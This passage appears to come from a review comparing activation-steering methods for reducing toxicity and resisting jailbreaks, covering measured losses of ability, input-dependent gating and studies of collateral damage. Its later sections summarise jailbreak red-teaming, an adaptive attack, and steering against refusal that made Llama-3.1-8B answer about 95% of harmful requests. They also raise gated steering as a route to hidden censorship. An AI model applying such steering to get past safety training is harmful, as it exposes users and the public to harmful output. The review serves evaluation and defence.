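On RTP, the claim holds for the two smallest models. LinEAS tied with the baseline on Qwen-1.5B and was slightly ahead on Gemma2-2B. The baseline led on DeepSeek-7B, though within the variation between runs, and led by more on Qwen-7B. On TET, the baseline won on all four models. The gap was small on Gemma2-2B, but on the two 7-billion-parameter models LinEAS left more than twice as much toxic text, for example 15.39% against 6.59% on Qwen-7B. The gap remained with more data. With 1,024 sentences in each set, the baseline left 5.28% toxic text on Qwen-7B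 and LinEAS left 13.92%.

This baseline is unusually strong because it has access to the test classifier, and Rodríguez and colleagues present it that way. That access may also make the baseline look better than it is, since the adapter could have learned to write toxic text that this classifier misses. They did not score the outputs with a second judge, which would have helped settle this.

They also left out more ordinary forms of fine-tuning, such as further training on polite text or on pairs of answers ranked by people. The closest method they tested was ReFT, which trains small changes to a model's internal representations. ReFT reduced toxicity less than LinEAS did on three of the four models and damaged all four more. The abstract of the final version, by Rodriguez and colleagues, makes the more cautious claim that LinEAS is "competitive with" methods that have access to strong supervision.

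Training time is a better argument for LinEAS, which took about a tenth as long to fit as the reinforcement-learning baseline. But it took 35 times as long as Linear-AcT, and whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the model. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS halved the remaining toxicity on TET, but on the two 7-billion-parameter models it gained little or nothing.

### Tuning changes the ranking

With more data, the advantage of LinEAS over the simpler methods mostly disappears. When Rodríguez and colleagues used 1,024 sentences per set, ITI-c became the best of the steering methods that left Gemma2-2B's abilities largely intact. It produced 0.30% toxic text on RTP and 2.68% on TET, compared with 0.95% and 3.46% for LinEAS. On the other three models, Linear-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS on TET. These results contradict the researchers' claim in the caption that LinEAS outperforms all other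 methods on TET "by a large margin".

The results also depend on which layers are steered. The main comparison uses the best type of layer for each method, which is the normalisation layers for LinEAS and the attention output for ITI-c and Linear-AcT. When the researchers applied all three at the attention output of Gemma2-2B, LinEAS came last, with 8.78% toxic text on TET against 7.15% for ITI-c. At the normalisation layers of DeepSeek-7B, ITI-c and Linear-AcT made the model more toxic, while LinEAS reduced toxicity on RTP from 4.30% to 2.30%. LinEAS reduced toxicity in both places on all four models, so it is the safest choice for someone who can't test several placements.

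CAA shows most clearly how much tuning can matter. In the LinEAS paper, it ran at its default strength and either broke the model or did almost nothing. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with Rodríguez as last author, gave CAA a fairer test by varying the strength of each method. It reported the lowest toxicity each method reached with perplexity rising by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy falling by no more than 3%. The table gives that paper's toxicity results on TET, from the version dated 31 July 2026.

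| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |

When both methods were held to the same limits on lost ability, plain CAA beat plain LinEAS on Gemma 2 and the larger Qwen model, and lost clearly only on the smaller Qwen. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues call LinEAS the strongest single method, but at these limits that is true only on the smaller Qwen.

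The result for Gemma 2 is probably unfair to LinEAS. All methods in this comparison act at the attention output, where LinEAS did badly on that model before. LinEAS also had 150 training steps instead of 1,000. But placement doesn't explain why LinEAS lost on the larger Qwen model, because in the earlier paper it removed more toxicity from that model at the attention output than at the normalisation layers.

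A well-tuned mean shift, the simplest method, seems to reduce toxicity about as well as LinEAS, which seems mainly to save the work of tuning. The paper proposes a gate that varies the steering strength with the input. Adding it reduced toxicity further for all three methods, and CAA with the gate beat every version of LinEAS on the larger Qwen model.

### Two concepts at once, and prompting

LinEAS has a clearer advantage when developers combine adjustments. In the 2025 preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted separate maps for five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), using 50 sentences for each. They then applied the maps two at a time while Gemma2-2B continued "Once upon a time", and used a language model to check which concepts appeared.

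With one map at a time, the concept appeared in 82% of sentences from Linear-AcT and 73% of those from LinEAS without the sparsity penalty. With two maps, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of sentences from Linear-AcT, against 19% from LinEAS with the penalty. LinEAS reached 16% without the penalty, so joint training accounts for most of the gain. Nineteen per cent is still low, and Rodríguez and colleagues say there is room for improvement. Simply asking the model to mention both concepts worked 17% of the time.

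A two-point lead over a single prompt on a small model is weak evidence of how steering compares with prompting in general. The toxicity tests are also inconclusive. The LinEAS paper tried one instruction, "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:", which raised Qwen-7B's toxicity from 3.9% to 6.8% on RTP but lowered it from 25% to 21% on TET. Suau and colleagues found that good prompts helped on average with Falcon-7B-instruct. A fair test would need several prompts and a model that follows instructions well.

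Wu, Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* because no benchmark existed for directly comparing prompting, fine-tuning and methods that work on a model's internal representations. They report that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features. The methods they list include supervised steering vectors and representation fine-tuning, but not AcT or LinEAS.

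## What do they cost the model, and where do they fail?

Steering usually lowers a small model's scores on knowledge tests by a point or two and makes it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The standard tests can miss larger losses, especially in how well the model writes and follows instructions. The methods also alter text that needs no change, and they miss behaviour that their example sentences don't cover. Against prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, Linear-AcT did worse on two of three models than a written reminder to behave responsibly.

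### Lost ability

AurA degrades some models much more than others. When Suau and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 5.98 to 7.96, the largest rise among the seven models. Perplexity rose by only 0.24 on Falcon-40B and fell on GPT-2-XL. But Llama 2's average score on the five question sets hardly changed, going from 53.1% to 52.9%. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only slightly, while its average score fell from 50.4% to 48.0%. Some of the lost points may come from the scoring, since Suau and colleagues traced a drop on one question set, TriviaQA, to longer answers.

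Nguyen and colleagues independently reran Linear-AcT and found that it lowered Gemma2-2B's MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 51.5%, which is about 230 more wrong answers. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 13.98 to 14.98. The perplexity of its own output, as scored by Mistral-7B, rose from 6.68 to 7.13, but that increase is smaller than the variation between runs. Llama3-8B lost about half as much accuracy on MMLU, and the perplexity of its output fell slightly.

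These losses are modest, but each measure can miss some kinds of damage. Perplexity on Wikipedia is averaged over sentences that people wrote, so it gives little indication of how well the model writes several paragraphs, where it has to build on its own mistakes. When perplexity is measured on the model's output, bland or repetitive text gets a good score because it is easy to predict. MMLU requires only one letter per question, so it doesn't test longer writing.

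*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026), which Rodríguez co-authored, reports an extreme case. With the paper's own steering method at its safest setting on Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 74.3% to 73.4%. But the fluency of the model's answers, as rated by another language model, fell from 99.8 to 6.1 out of 100, and its instruction-following score fell from 80.2 to 30.0. At its safest setting, Linear-AcT lowered MMLU accuracy as well, to the level of guessing.

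AurA also makes the model much worse at predicting toxic text. The median rise in perplexity on toxic comments was 193, which Suau and colleagues count as a success. But the same change may make the model worse at summarising a hostile email or moderating a forum, and tests on Wikipedia text and common-sense questions would not detect that.

### Steering text that doesn't need it

AurA, AcT and LinEAS apply the same maps regardless of the input's topic. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate the problem using bananas as an inoffensive stand-in for toxic content. They fitted CAA, ITI and LinEAS with 32 sentences about bananas as the source set and 32 refusals to discuss the content as the target set, then had the steered models continue "Once upon a time".

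The unmodified model began a story about an old man in a forest who had two sons. With CAA, the story turned into a remark about creating an instance of a "User" class, and with ITI it turned into computer code. With LinEAS, the model began to quote an ancient Chinese text that it dated to 1905. The steering didn't reliably remove bananas either, since the models with CAA and ITI still answered "bananas" when the prompt was about what a monkey loves to eat.

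This is a single example that the researchers chose, and the set-up exaggerates the problem. One set contains facts and the other contains refusals, so the maps push all text towards refusals. Toxic and polite comments have more in common than facts and refusals do.

The researchers' remedy, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), adds a gate to each steered layer. For each token, the gate estimates how much the activations resemble the source set and adjusts the strength accordingly:

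T_DSAS(t) = (1 − h(t))·t + h(t)·T(t)

h(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·t + b))

Here t is the token's activation vector, T is the map from any steering method, and h(t) is the gate's estimate, between 0 and 1. If the map would change an activation from 6 to 3, a gate value of 0.9 gives 3.3 and 0.1 gives 5.7.

To fit θ and b, the researchers need a third set of sentences, the control set, which steering should leave unchanged. They average the activations over each sentence and train a linear classifier to tell source sentences from control sentences. They compress the activations to five dimensions before training because, with only 32 sentences in each set and thousands of activations per layer, a classifier could easily separate the two sets by accidental differences. The gate needs little computation, but developers can't merge it into the weights, as they can with AurA, because its value changes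 with every token.

The gate's benefit varies between models. On the TET prompts, with the same limits on lost ability as before, adding the gate to LinEAS reduced toxicity from 9.78% to 3.98% on Qwen-1.5B but only from 15.57% to 12.80% on Qwen-7B. CAST, an earlier method that makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, reduced toxicity on Qwen-7B to 11.13%. The gate also didn't restore the abilities lost to steering. On Qwen-1.5B, MMLU accuracy was 59.5% with the gate and 59.2% without it, compared with 60.8% for the unmodified model. Toxicity was lower because the gate let the researchers steer harder with about the same loss of ability.

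They also tried training the gate and the LinEAS maps together. They had to penalize changes to control sentences, because otherwise the gate stayed near 1 for every input. On Gemma 2, joint training reduced toxicity to 0.91% at best, compared with 2.26% for the separately trained gate. It did not improve results on the two Qwen models.

DSAS depends on a good classifier. If a linear boundary can't separate source text from control text in some layer, the gate's values stay around 0.5 and every token gets about half the steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since the result is close to ordinary steering. It would be more harmful if the classifier confidently classified an unfamiliar kind of abuse as harmless, because the gate would then turn steering off on text that should be steered.

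### Hostile prompts

AurA counteracted most of the toxic instructions that Suau and colleagues gave Falcon-7B-instruct, but it failed on a few that asked the model to be mostly unethical and foolish. The researchers say this is because the Wikipedia comments they used to find toxic neurons don't necessarily capture those traits.

Assogba and colleagues ran a harder test using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They combined 808 harmful requests with 12 known jailbreaks and tried several defences on four instruction-tuned models. They fitted Linear-AcT with the jailbreak prompts as the source set and the plain requests as the target set, to make the model react to a disguised request as it would to a plain one, usually by refusing. They fitted CAA to the same data.

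Their own method, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder, which turns one layer's activations into at least 65,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers compare features only on the words of the harmful request, with and without the jailbreak around them. They keep the features that shift consistently, according to a statistical test, and shift those back when the model is in use.

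The table gives each defence's safety score, followed by its score on the instruction-following test. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers on a 100-point scale. For the three steering methods, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered MMLU, fluency or instruction-following scores by no more than 10 points.

| Defence | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
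|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 65.7 | 56.2 / 81.1 | 67.5 / 84.5 | 53.3 / 80.2 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 60.1 / 67.7 | 63.8 / 80.6 | 77.3 / 84.8 | 64.1 / 82.0 |
| Linear-AcT | 56.2 / 60.6 | 60.9 / 76.7 | no result | 68.8 / 74.0 |
| CAA | 60.4 / 55.9 | 70.1 / 73.1 | 67.4 / 84.4 | 57.3 / 71.5 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 56.4 | 70.5 / 71.9 | 74.1 / 77.7 | 70.4 / 72.8 |

On both Gemma models, a reminder to answer responsibly made the model safer than Linear-AcT did and barely degraded it. On Qwen, Linear-AcT beat the reminder and came close to CC-Delta. Linear-AcT has no result for Llama at this limit, probably because every useful setting degraded the model too much. Without the limit, all three steering methods reached safety scores above 97, but largely by breaking the model. Linear-AcT's fluency score fell below 3 out of 100 on three of the four models.

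CC-Delta was the safest of the steering methods on all four models, though it beat CAA on Gemma2-9B by only 0.4 points. It lost between 6.8 and 9.4 points on instruction-following, more than Linear-AcT lost on the same models. Assogba and colleagues found that instruction-following fell roughly linearly as safety rose. Jailbreaks are instructions too, so steering a model to ignore them may also make it worse at following legitimate ones.

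CC-Delta's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers fitted the steering methods to five jailbreaks and tested them on the other seven. CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than CAA or Linear-AcT on all four models, most clearly on Llama. A thirteenth attack, which adapts to the model, was much harder to resist. Within the 10-point limit, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 32, while CAA raised it only to 18.

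The researchers suspect that sparse features do better because a single ordinary activation takes part in many concepts, so shifting it to counter a jailbreak also disturbs unrelated ones. Sparse features separate concepts more cleanly, and the statistical test picks out the relevant features, whereas Linear-AcT changes every activation in the chosen layers. Sparse features were not enough by themselves, since Llama's usefulness collapsed when the researchers dropped both the statistical test and the focus on the request's own words.

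Once a developer has fixed the features and the strength, CC-Delta amounts to adding one constant vector to a layer's ordinary activations, as CAA does. CC-Delta's advantage over CAA therefore comes from choosing a better direction. Linear-AcT can rescale activations as well as shift them, but this didn't make up for CC-Delta's better direction.

Screening prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, raised safety scores to between 79 and 84, compared with 63 to 74 for CC-Delta within the 10-point limit. CC-Delta can score higher than the filter, but only by degrading the model more. The comparison doesn't count harmless requests that the filter would wrongly block. Latent adversarial training, a form of fine-tuning that used about twice as much data, beat every steering method in the table on Qwen, with scores of 79.5 for safety and 76.5 for instruction-following,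 but on Llama it reduced fluency to 32 out of 100.

### Collateral damage and leftover error

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies how steering damages unrelated abilities. The researchers, a different team from the one that reran AcT, steered four models towards answering harmful requests and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. On Gemma-2-9B, ActAdd reduced accuracy by 10–20% when it was strong enough to make the model answer 30–40% of the harmful requests.

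They define collateral damage as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the activation vector before steering and x is the vector afterwards. The matrix Σ records how strongly the model uses each direction on ordinary text, and which activations tend to vary together. A push along a heavily used direction counts as more damage than an equal push along a rarely used one. On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. That is less impressive than it sounds, because stronger steering increases the measure and lowers accuracy at the same time, so almost any measure of the size of the change would show a correlation.

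Their own method is designed to find the change that does the least collateral damage. It was up to 20% more accurate than ActAdd at the same success rate. But it was barely better than rotating the activation vector towards the target direction. Average accuracy on Gemma-2-9B was 72.2% with their method and 71.9% with rotation. Most of the improvement over ActAdd therefore seems to come from keeping the vector's length unchanged.

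Nguyen and colleagues, who reran AcT, prove that steering by an average difference, as ActAdd and Mean-AcT do, generally leaves a lasting gap between the steered activations and the target. The correction shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, while each layer adds new error because individual prompts differ from the average. If each layer halves the gap and then adds 1, the gap settles at 2. Their method also corrects for the gaps accumulated in earlier layers. On Gemma2-2B, the lower toxicity came with the highest Wikipedia perplexity and the lowest MMLU accuracy of all the methods they compared.

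These findings mostly concern fixed vectors and may not carry over to Linear-AcT or LinEAS. Both criticisms apply most directly to Mean-AcT, which is a fixed shift. Linear-AcT ignores which activations normally vary together, so some collateral damage is likely, but the study gives no figure for it. LinEAS accounts for how early changes affect later layers, which should reduce the leftover gap, but its main training objective does not penalize disturbing unrelated text.

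*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), which Rodríguez co-authored, examines the more general question of how controllable these models are by any method. It defines a model as controllable over a range of outputs if, from nearly every starting prompt, some input can produce each output in that range. The researchers asked three small models for text with a given formality between 0 and 1, and gave them feedback over five turns. No model covered the whole range without worked examples, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did when given five. SmolLM3-3B did not cover it even with the five examples.

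A model that can produce every level of formality may still miss the level a user requests. In a test with one turn and no examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random answers would miss by 0.33. Cheng and colleagues call controllability "surprisingly fragile". Their experiments tested prompting, so the results are not evidence against AcT or LinEAS. The same framework could test steering, for example by checking whether a given λ has the same effect from nearly every starting prompt.

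### Untested problems and misuse

The AurA, AcT and LinEAS papers test toxicity, truthfulness and added concepts such as football, mostly on open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They don't test deception or long agentic tasks. Suau and colleagues tried AurA only on toxicity, though they expect it to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent.

Deception doesn't fit that description well, because a deceptive sentence can look just like an honest mistake. Researchers would need examples in which they know what the model took to be true. TruthfulQA doesn't provide them, because it tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, not whether it is hiding something. The toxicity tests use separate, short continuations, so they don't measure how a small error can affect every later step of a long task.

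The methods also have harmful uses. Suau and colleagues warn that AurA could lead to censorship tools, because in theory it can suppress any concept. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give the same warning about DSAS and add that it could be used for jailbreaking. They argue that the gate creates no new ability to produce harmful content, since it only controls when an existing map applies. But the gate could make censorship harder to notice, because users have little reason to suspect a model that avoids one forbidden topic and otherwise behaves normally. The banana experiment is a harmless example of this.

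Steering can already jailbreak models. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, who developed the feedback method, steering against refusal succeeded on about 95% of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on six general benchmarks fell by about three points or less. The attack requires access to the model's activations, so the risk is greatest for models whose weights are public.
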